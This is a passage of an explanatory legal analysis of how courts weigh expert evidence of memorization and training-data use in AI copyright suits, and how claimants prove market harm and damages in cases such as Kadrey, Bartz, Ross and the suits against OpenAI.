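- Do specialists generally accept it?

No single factor is decisive, so a court can admit a method that has no published error rate. When Daubert returned to the Ninth Circuit, the court still excluded the families' experts. It also considered whether they had done their research independently of the lawsuit. Extraction tests meet this criterion better than a test invented for a single claimant, because researchers published them outside any one case.

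In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion, even one based on a reliable method, when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. Greene's forensic company measured how similar two voices sound and concluded that Google had trained on one of them, which is a wide gap. His case is in a California state court, where Rule 702 does not apply, but California judges also exclude speculative opinions and still require general acceptance for new scientific techniques.

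A judge can put off deciding whether to admit expert testimony, as in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2023) considered six motions to exclude experts, asking whether each witness was qualified, used a reliable method and gave testimony that fit the case. He excluded part of Alan Cox's testimony but left the motions about damages and substantial similarity for trial, because he had not relied on the testimony those motions challenged in his summary judgment opinion. Claimants depend much less on experts when they have documents a judge can read, as in 2025, when Bibas compared the headnotes, memos and judicial opinions himself.

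Courts also limit what an expert may discuss. In the Ninth Circuit, experts can help with the objective part of the substantial similarity test but have no role in the subjective part, which the jury decides. A musicologist could therefore compare Songmill's clip with "Tin Boats" note by note, but could not tell jurors what overall impression to take from the clip.

English courts have no direct equivalent of *Daubert*. An expert there needs the court's permission to give evidence and owes her main duty to the court, even though one side pays her. German judges usually appoint an expert themselves if they need one, and the court in *GEMA v. Suno* decided it did not need one.

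### Applying the factors

US judges have ruled on few of the methods described so far. The table applies the *Daubert* factors to what is known about them.

| Method | Error rate found in testing | Standards for using it | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records analysis | Varies with the search tool; an expert can measure it on documents known to be in the data | None for near matches | Courts routinely accept business records and text comparison |
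| Membership inference | False positives set at 1% rose to 99.7% when near-duplicates were in the data | None agreed | Researchers dispute its use as proof |
| Planted markers | 0.1% false positives with 1,000 strings; many misses | Published procedure | Accepted by leading critics of membership inference |
| Extraction | False positives of about 1.8% for 10 tokens and at most 0.04% for 50, in one test | Several definitions of a match | Broad for long, distinctive passages |
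| Log sampling | Sampling error can be calculated; bias from deleted logs cannot | Established for sampling, but not for what counts as a copy | Broad for random samples |
| Attribution scores | Correlation of about 0.4 with the effect of removing one passage; no general false positive rate | None agreed | Methods often disagree |
| Voice comparison | About 1% to 2% on human voices; unknown for the source of a synthetic voice | Guidelines for human speakers | Used in criminal cases, but not established for synthetic voices |

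Tests that extract long passages or detect planted markers fit the factors best, because an opponent can repeat them and the expert can explain why coincidence is unlikely without knowing everything in the training data. Membership inference has a large scientific literature, but under Rule 702 the claimant's expert still has to show that the published error rate applies to the defendant's model and the claimant's work. The expert usually lacks the comparison group needed to show this.

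Records analysis relies on searches that can miss things, and the News Plaintiffs dispute what OpenAI told the court about its search tools. To measure the miss rate, an expert could plant 1,000 altered articles in a copy of the dataset and count how many the search finds. If it finds 950, she can report a miss rate of about 5% for articles altered in that way.

A judge may also ask whether a result about models in general applies to the claimant. Courts make a similar distinction in cases over toxic products, where a plaintiff has to prove that a substance can cause an illness and then that it caused hers. Brothers, Drosick and colleagues (2026), in *A Recipe for Exclusion*, report that in March the federal court for Northern California excluded the plaintiffs' experts on the first point in baby food litigation. The same court is hearing *Concord v. Anthropic* and the Mosaic case. An expert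 there could easily show that language models can memorize books, but she would still need evidence about the particular model and book, since memorization varies so much between them.

### An AI model as the expert's judge

In *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, authors are suing the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML. The court is due to consider next whether the authors' expert, who relied on ChatGPT, may testify. The defendants want to exclude him on the ground that he merely repeated ChatGPT's answers. According to Mealey's, the authors say his opinion is that a model memorized their styles as well as their works.

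Judge Charles Breyer has not ruled on motions to exclude two witnesses, Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) reports that he moved the video hearing on those motions, and on both sides' motions for summary judgment, from October 30 to December 18. Shan, a computer scientist, is probably the witness who used ChatGPT.

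Whether a test that uses ChatGPT is reliable depends on what the expert asks it. ChatGPT has no access to another model's weights or training data, so its answer on whether that model memorized a book would be worthless. But an expert can reasonably give ChatGPT a passage from the book and an output from the other model, and ask whether the output copies the passage. The expert can then check ChatGPT's accuracy on pairs that people have already classified, including outputs from a model that wasn't trained on the book.

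Even an accurate AI judge can produce mostly false positives if real copies are rare. Suppose it recognizes 95% of copies and wrongly flags 5% of other outputs. Among 10,000 outputs with 20 real copies, it would flag 19 of the copies and 499 outputs that were not copies. About 96% of its positive results would be wrong, so a person would have to read all 518. For verbatim copying, ordinary text-matching software is simpler and easier to defend.

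The opinion about style is easier to challenge. Literary critics may disagree about whether a paragraph imitates an author, so an expert has no agreed answers to measure ChatGPT's errors against. The defendants can also argue that the opinion does not fit the case, because copyright doesn't protect style.

The authors could still prove copying without the expert. PayAuthors reports that MosaicML has admitted downloading Books3 and the books in RedPajama, another public dataset. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* reports that Judge Breyer refused to dismiss a claim that Databricks copied the books during the early development of its DBRX model, although Databricks objected that the authors had not alleged that the books were used in the model's actual training. The expert's testimony matters more for showing whether a model retained the books and what it can produce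 from them.

### The *Times*'s exhibit of copied articles

When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, it attached Exhibit J, a set of about 100 outputs that closely matched its articles. OpenAI later alleged that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get such results. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that on March 3, OpenAI asked Judge Wang for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and for permission to question the expert consultant who had worked on it. It is unclear whether she granted the request.

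Federal rules treat consultants differently from expert witnesses. An expert who will testify generally has to provide a report and disclose the facts and data she considered. If an expert will not testify, the other side can question her only in exceptional circumstances. This lets lawyers investigate a claim without having to disclose every unfavorable result to their opponent. But the *Times* had put its consultant's work in its public complaint, so OpenAI had a good reason to ask how the consultant produced it.

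In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a magistrate judge ordered a group of authors in 2024 to hand over their tests of ChatGPT, including the failed ones. The district judge largely disagreed. She treated the prompts as protected legal work because the authors' lawyers had written them to investigate the case. She required disclosure only of the material behind the examples in the complaint.

That ruling protects lawyers' investigations, but it can keep a court from seeing the failed attempts. If the *Times* made 30,000 attempts and chose 100 outputs, those outputs could still prove memorization, but they wouldn't show how often users receive copied articles. An expert who testifies about that rate needs to disclose every attempt.

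### The struck report on market dilution

In October 2026, Judge Stein struck Michael Lasinski's supplemental expert report in the authors' cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. The report concerned market dilution, the theory that a flood of AI-made books harms the market for an author's work even if none of them copies it. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) reports that the order also barred the authors from relying on the paper "Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books", by another of their experts, Tuhin Chakrabarty, and colleagues.

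The defendants claimed that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded the paper, which the plaintiffs and the researchers denied in sworn declarations. On October 2 the plaintiffs told the court that they would no longer rely on the paper. Four days later, the judge granted the defendants' motion "without opposition" in a single paragraph.

The order therefore does not address whether the paper's method was sound or who paid for it, and it leaves the authors' other evidence of market harm in place. An opponent who cites it as a ruling that dilution evidence is unreliable misreads it. The authors' law firm also represents the plaintiffs in *Mosaic*, where it filed a notice about the same paper.

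Funding by a litigant does not make research inadmissible, since nearly every expert witness is paid. But it does affect how independent a judge considers a published study. An expert who cites her own paper should disclose who funded it before the other side finds out.

### False citations

Careless use of AI has also damaged expert evidence. In April 2025, Anthropic filed a declaration by one of its data scientists, Olivia Chen, in a dispute over how many records of Claude's conversations the company had to produce in *Concord v. Anthropic*. The declaration cited and correctly linked to a real article in a statistics journal, but gave it a made-up title and the wrong authors. Anthropic's lawyers said they had used Claude to format the citation and had not noticed the errors.

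Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck the paragraph containing the citation and said the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration, but she did not rule that Chen's statistical method was unreliable. The larger sampling question did not depend on the citation alone. In a later letter in its own case, OpenAI (2025) stated that Anthropic had offered to produce 5 million prompts and outputs without filtering them for relevance.

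Other courts have treated such errors differently. In *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a Utah medical billing case described in Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025), the plaintiff's expert admitted at his deposition that he had used ChatGPT to help draft a report full of misquotations. The plaintiff immediately tried to replace him, while the defendants asked the court to exclude him and award them costs. In litigation over the blood-pressure drug valsartan, a ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) let an expert testify despite his failure to verify his sources, on the grounds that his scientific method was otherwise reliable and lawyers could question him about the citations at trial. The district judge later treated an appeal from that ruling as moot because the defendant had won the case.

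The valsartan approach makes sense when the expert's calculation doesn't rely on the bad citation, but less sense when she cites a nonexistent study for her error rate, because the court needs that rate and nothing supports it.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers expert testimony, but a party might offer a machine's conclusion without calling an expert witness. For example, Whelan could file a printout from an attribution tool stating that "Tin Boats" contributed 40% of Songmill's chorus. Proposed Rule 707 would let a court admit such evidence only if it met the same reliability requirements as an expert's testimony. The rule would not apply to the output of simple scientific instruments.

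The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025, and the comment period closed on February 16, 2026. The rule was not in force as of early December 2026. On the normal timetable, it could take effect no earlier than December 1, 2027, and only if the Supreme Court adopts it and Congress does not block it.

The proposal would have little effect on the Mosaic dispute, because the authors have an expert and Rule 702 already applies to him. It also shouldn't stop Whelan from playing the Songmill clip to a jury, because the clip is the alleged copy and she would be offering it for what it contains. She would still have to prove that it came from Songmill. The attribution score is different because a jury would have to trust the machine's analysis before giving the score any weight.

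### Repeating a test when the model changes

An opposing expert can't properly check a test if the model tested no longer exists. Companies update their products often, and a name such as ChatGPT can cover many models. Some developers let programmers request a dated version, which should stay the same until the company withdraws it. An expert should use one if she can. If the weights are public, she can save the file and record its hash, which changes if anyone alters the file.

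She also has to record the settings, including the temperature (which controls how often the software picks less probable tokens), the maximum length of the answer, and any hidden instructions the product adds to the prompt. She should note whether the system could search the web or recall earlier conversations. If Songmill could search the web during Whelan's test but not during its maker's, the two experts tested different configurations. When an AI model scores the outputs, as in *Mosaic*, she needs the same records for that model.

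Even identical settings may not reproduce the same output, because small differences in how a company's servers process requests can change an answer even when the settings are meant to remove chance. Another expert should still be able to reproduce the rate at which a prompt produces a passage. If that rate is 1.2%, a run of 1,000 tries will usually yield between 6 and 19 copies, so one expert's result of 7 does not contradict another's result of 15.

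Rare outputs are harder for a second expert to confirm. If Suno reproduced a melody once in every 176 tries on average, a second expert who also made 176 tries would have about a 37% chance of never seeing it. That expert would need about 530 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Full prompt logs let an opponent check an expert's tests after a company withdraws a model. The logs should contain every prompt and answer in order, with the time and model version, and the code that sent the prompts. They cannot show how the model would have responded to a different prompt, so a claimant should ask early for an order that the company preserve the model. Such an order matters most for unreleased models. OpenAI says the news publishers' experts tested models of this kind, and nobody can repeat those tests without OpenAI's cooperation.

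Courts have begun to treat an expert's prompts as part of her method. Mayer Brown (2026) describes a case in which the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, hired the historian Naomi Oreskes as an expert on climate science. She and her assistant used a commercial AI tool to search the defendants' documents for relevant material. She disclosed this in her report, but the defendants also moved to obtain the prompts and the tool's answers, and Magistrate Judge Farrish granted their motion on May 18, 2026. The order drew an objection on June 2. The case did not involve copyright, but an expert who prompts a model to test what it memorized has even more reason to expect such a request, because the prompts determine her result.

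The record should also include failed attempts and abandoned methods. If an expert runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, she has a 64% chance of at least one positive result even if the model never trained on the work. She can avoid that problem by writing down the prompts, the number of tries and the definition of a match before she starts. Whelan's lawyers could have a consultant explore Songmill first, then have a separate expert carry out a fixed plan. The other side would receive all of that expert's results, whether or not they helped Whelan.

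## How is harm from the outputs shown?

Whelan could prove that Songmill copied her chorus but be unable to show that the copying caused her any loss. That would not defeat her infringement claim, but it could reduce her damages and help the defendant's fair use defense. The evidence she needs depends on how the loss came about.

| Kind of loss | How it happens | Useful evidence | Rival explanations |
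|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | People get a copy from the model and don't buy the work | Sales before and after, compared with similar works; output logs | Sales were falling anyway; free copies elsewhere |
| Lost license fees | The developer takes for free what others pay for | Existing licenses for the same use | Those licenses paid for something else |
| Market dilution | Buyers choose AI-made works that copy nothing from hers | Sales in markets with many and few AI-made works | More competition from human authors; changes in taste or in a store's rankings |
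| Loss of control over a likeness | Someone uses her voice or face without permission | Her usual fee; surveys of whether audiences think she agreed | Audiences recognized someone else, or nobody |

### Lost sales

Suppose "Tin Boats" had 1,000 paid streams a month before Songmill's launch and 700 afterward. Songs usually lose listeners as they age, so an expert would compare it with folk songs of similar age and popularity. If those songs lost 20% of their streams over the same period, she would expect "Tin Boats" to have 800, so only 100 of the 300 lost streams would still need explaining.

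Songmill may not have caused the loss of those 100 streams either, since a streaming service could have dropped the song from a playlist that month. If output logs show that Songmill gave the chorus to 40 users in a year, those copies are unlikely to have reduced her streams by 1,200, unless the users shared them widely.

For a news publisher, the harm is usually lost visits to its website. Comparing traffic before and after ChatGPT's launch gives weak evidence because Google began putting its own AI summaries above its search results in the same period. A survey could ask ChatGPT users what they would have read otherwise, but people are poor judges of what they would have done. The best evidence would come from an experiment that only OpenAI could run, in which it kept the publishers' articles out of the answers given to a random group of users, then compared how often those users and other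 users visited the publishers' sites.

Harm is easier to show for pirated downloads, because a free copy of a whole book directly replaces a purchase. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup found that Anthropic's pirated library had displaced demand for the authors' books copy for copy. But that loss comes from the download, not from any output, and it may be small. If OpenAI had bought one copy of each of the 194 books in the authors' motion at an assumed $20 each, it would have spent $3,880. The authors therefore rely on the harm that would result if everyone downloaded pirated copies, which the fair use test allows.

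### Lost license fees

Anyone who copies without permission could have paid for a license. If the unpaid fee always counted as market harm, market harm would always weigh against fair use. The Second Circuit limited this circular argument in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about company researchers who photocopied journal articles. The court counted only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Photocopying licenses qualified because the Copyright Clearance Center already sold them.

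The authors suing OpenAI say that a similar market now exists for training. In their brief on the 194 books, Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026), they count more than 120 publicly disclosed licenses between content providers and AI companies. They say companies have paid well over $1 billion to use books in training. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, supports them in its own brief.

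The law professor Matthew Sag answers in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that licenses bought for access or to avoid litigation don't establish a broader market, and that nobody could license content at the scale of the internet. His objection about litigation has some merit, because the authors' total covers compensation for past use as well as new licenses, so it may include Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a piracy dispute in *Bartz*. The authors' best evidence of a market would be a license for the plain text of books, signed before anyone threatened to sue.

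The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* refused to count lost fees for training, but the trial judge in *Ross* counted a potential market for AI training data. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Ross had not offered enough evidence that no such market existed. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, Ross had asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters had refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then paid LegalEase for the training memos, which shows that the material had a price, but Thomson Reuters would not have collected a fee from Ross because it had refused to grant the license.

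The authors' brief has a similar problem. They argue that OpenAI had no good reason to copy their books because, they say, it admits it could have built a working language model without them. If so, OpenAI might have left the books out instead of paying for them. This matters less when a court calculates damages. In *Davis v. The Gap* (2001), the retailer ran an advertisement showing a designer's eyewear without his permission. The Second Circuit let him seek the market value of a license, whether or not Gap would have been willing to buy one.

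Performers with likeness claims can also seek the fee they would have charged and compensation for harm that has no market price. In the case over a Tom Waits sound-alike in a corn chip ad, the jury awarded Waits $100,000 for the value of his services, $200,000 for injury to his feelings and $75,000 for damage to his reputation, before punitive damages. The award for his feelings was closer to his actual loss than the fee was, because he had never wanted the fee.

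### Market dilution

A novelist who claims dilution has to prove more causal steps. She has to show that AI-written books entered her market and that readers bought them in place of books like hers. She also has to show that the defendant's model produced those books, and that it was able to because it was trained on copyrighted books.

The Authors Guild brief is most useful on the first two points. It cites research finding that the number of new books surged after ChatGPT's release and that AI-generated books have reached the top of Amazon's Kindle lists. One study found that as books with substantial AI-generated text took those places, other books as a category sold worse than before. The court has since barred the authors from relying on one dilution paper, which may be among the studies they cite.

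Rankings exaggerate the effect on sales. A top-100 list has a fixed number of places, so every AI-written book on it displaces another book, even if total sales are growing. Suppose readers used to buy a million romance novels a year, all by human authors, and now buy 980,000 by human authors and 50,000 by AI. The human authors have lost 20,000 sales, not 50,000, because the other 30,000 purchases are additional. Even the loss of 20,000 may have another cause, such as readers turning to fantasy.

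A comparison group is hard to find. Every romance novel competes with the AI-written ones, so an expert can't use other romance novels to estimate what sales would have been without them. Comparing romance with a genre that has few AI-written books may mislead, because people who publish AI-written books presumably choose genres that are already selling well. The expert also needs a reliable way to identify AI-written text, and a rule for books that a person wrote with some help from ChatGPT.

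The last link, that copying the books caused the dilution, is the hardest to prove. If a model trained only on licensed and public-domain text could write romance novels that sell equally well, the copyrighted books did not cause the dilution. The authors say that high-quality prose made OpenAI's models better at writing, which is plausible, but they also argue that OpenAI could have done without their books. OpenAI could reply that AI-written novels would then have flooded the market anyway. A developer could test this by training one model with the books and one without, then having readers choose between the two models' novels. No single book among millions is likely to make a measurable difference. The fair use test helps here too, because courts applying it consider widespread copying of the same kind and can therefore assess all the books together.

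### *Kadrey* and *Bartz*

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria accepted that dilution can count against fair use. He reasoned that "indirect substitution is still substitution," because a human author loses a sale when a reader buys an AI-written romance novel instead, even if the AI copied nothing. He expected the effect to be weaker for established authors but feared that it would keep readers from discovering the next Agatha Christie.

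But the authors had barely raised the dilution argument and offered no meaningful evidence for it, while Meta's expert found no effect on the authors' sales. The judge therefore ruled for Meta. His view of dilution did not change the outcome, so it does not bind other courts. The ruling also does not establish that Meta's models caused no dilution.

His reasoning may also help the plaintiffs in the OpenAI case less than they suggest. They describe themselves as some of the best-known authors in the world, and their 194 books have sold hundreds of millions of copies. By his account, dilution threatens such authors least. They say they also represent the interests of other copyright holders, but evidence about unknown writers would not show a loss to a plaintiff such as George R.R. Martin.

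Judge Alsup had rejected the theory in *Bartz* two days earlier. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. In his view, copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition, so better sales data would not have helped them. *Training on Trial* (2026) notes that the two judges disagreed about market harm as well as piracy.

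### Direct competition in *Ross*

Thomson Reuters had a simpler case, because Ross was selling a rival product to the same customers. Montgomery-Reeves recounts that Ross ran advertisements comparing its service with Westlaw and set prices "in line with" Westlaw's. Ross's executives hoped that the service would be a substitute for Westlaw, and some law firms switched. The Third Circuit held that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair, because undisputed evidence showed that Ross had "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used them for a highly similar purpose.

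That evidence shows competition, but not how much of it the headnotes caused. A firm may have switched because it liked asking questions in plain language, a feature Ross might have offered with other training data. The court did not have to quantify the loss to reject fair use. If Thomson Reuters sought damages for lost customers, it would have to address how much of the loss the headnotes caused. The damages period would be short because Ross closed its platform in 2021.

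The trial judge placed the burden of proof on Ross, which failed to show that its copying would leave the market unharmed. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that Thomson Reuters relied heavily on that point at a hearing in the appeal, and that the judges questioned whether the analysis should depend on the burden at all. Ross argued that there was no market for individual headnotes, and none for headnotes as training data because nobody else had used them that way.

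Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, reads the decision as depending on the model's purpose. On that reading, the decision helps claimants most when a developer trains on a company's material to build a replacement for that company's product. A general-purpose chatbot fits this pattern less easily, although the authors say OpenAI's own staff have shown such a purpose. They quote a tweet in which the head of OpenAI's work on writing quality called it his "research mission" to finish Martin's *A Song of Ice and Fire* with GPT. The tweet is evidence of an aim, though it may have been a joke, and it does not show any lost sales.

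### The dispute before Judge Stein

The US government sided with OpenAI on September 1, 2026. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the Department of Justice argues that training and outputs are separate uses, which a court must judge separately. It says that training alone can't replace a sale, because it shows the public nothing. It also says that because nobody can own a genre, an output can cause the relevant kind of harm only if it is substantially similar to a work's protected expression.

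The department criticizes *Kadrey* for merging the two uses, and gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It argues that, on the *Kadrey* court's logic, she would have been liable to him whenever she published. The authors answer that a language model differs from a student because it can produce an unlimited number of books at almost no cost. Both points are fair, since copyright has never made writers pay for what they learned from a book, and no writer could flood a market alone. Sales data can show how much AI output is entering the market, but the courts must decide whether the amount matters legally.

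The statement also conflicts with the U.S. Copyright Office's report on AI training. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains that the office treated both competing outputs and potential licensing markets as relevant to fair use. The department says the office's view deserves no deference, but the department's own statement does not bind the court either.

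Sag agrees with the department about dilution but finds its separation of training from outputs too categorical. He imagines a model trained only on the *Harry Potter* novels that reliably produces new stories with J.K. Rowling's characters, settings and plots. He argues that ignoring those stories when judging the training would be artificial. He would judge the two uses separately but let evidence about outputs inform the analysis of training.

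*Ross* is also hard to reconcile with the government's position. Ross's search engine returned passages from judicial opinions, so its outputs copied none of the headnotes. The trial judge still counted competition from that product as market harm, and the Third Circuit affirmed his judgment four weeks after the department filed its statement. Judge Stein does not have to follow that decision because his court is in the Second Circuit.

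He does have to follow *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), in which the Second Circuit rejected a fair use defense for a website that lent free digital copies of whole books. The authors cite it for the rules that the defendant has to prove its use does not compete in the relevant market, and that a court can logically infer harm without sales data. The first rule helps them considerably. The second is less useful for dilution, because a court needs little evidence to infer that a free copy of a novel will replace a sale of the same novel, but much more to infer that a different novel will.

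Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that Microsoft has also asked for judgment in its favor. On November 6, Judge Stein approved the filing of 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals, according to Hendrix. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that several of them attack the dilution theory. As of early December 2026, the judge does not appear to have ruled.

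### What damages require

If the fair use defense fails, US law gives the owner a choice of two measures of damages, one of which is her actual loss plus the infringer's profits from the infringement, excluding any profits already counted in that loss. She has to prove that the infringement caused her loss. To recover profits, she first has to prove the infringer's revenue. The infringer then has to prove its expenses and how much of the profit came from other sources.

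That rule covers only revenue with a reasonable connection to the infringement. In *Davis*, the designer could not rely on the revenue of Gap's whole corporate group when his eyewear had appeared in one advertisement. An AI company can also argue that any one work contributed very little. If Songmill's maker earned $10 million in profit from a model trained on a million songs, an equal division would give Whelan $10. She could argue for more because Songmill had memorized her chorus, but no attribution method can yet calculate her share reliably.

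The owner can instead seek statutory damages, which require no proof of loss or profit. A court can award $750 to $30,000 per work, up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, or as little as $200 if the infringer proves that it had no reason to know it was infringing. To qualify for them, the owner generally must have registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. The owner gets one award per work, however many copies the defendant made. Even a single infringing copy of "Tin Boats" could bring Whelan at least $750, compared with $10 for her share of the profits.

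The table multiplies the amounts per work by the number of works in three claims. It assumes that every work qualifies for a separate award.

| Works infringed | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tin Boats" | $750 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| The authors' 194 books | $145,500 | $5.8 million | $29.1 million |
| The 6.3 million works that the news publishers' experts say OpenAI used | $4.7 billion | $189 billion | $945 billion |

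With sums like these, total damages depend far more on the number of works than on the loss from any one of them. OpenAI says the publishers have no evidence of copying for about 4.5 million other works. At the minimum award per work, damages for those works missing from the search results would total about $3.4 billion.

The assumption of separate awards may not hold, because the law treats all parts of a compilation as one work. With a separate award for each article, the minimum for the *Times*'s roughly six million articles from 1928 to 2024 would be $4.5 billion. If each daily issue counted as one work, there would be about 35,000 awards, and the minimum would be $26 million. The Second Circuit looks at whether the owner issued the works separately or together, so the *Times* has a better claim to separate awards for articles it also published individually online.

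Statutory damages can put a lot of pressure on defendants to settle. In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, four times the statutory minimum, although no author had proved a lost sale. Evidence of loss can still affect the size of an award within the statutory range, since courts consider the owner's lost revenue along with the infringer's savings and state of mind.

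A claimant who wants a court to stop the copying must also show harm that money cannot repair. In March 2025 Judge Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on the music publishers' lyrics while *Concord* was pending, because the publishers had not shown such harm. They had argued that the training damaged the market for licensing lyrics to AI companies, but money can usually compensate for lost license fees.
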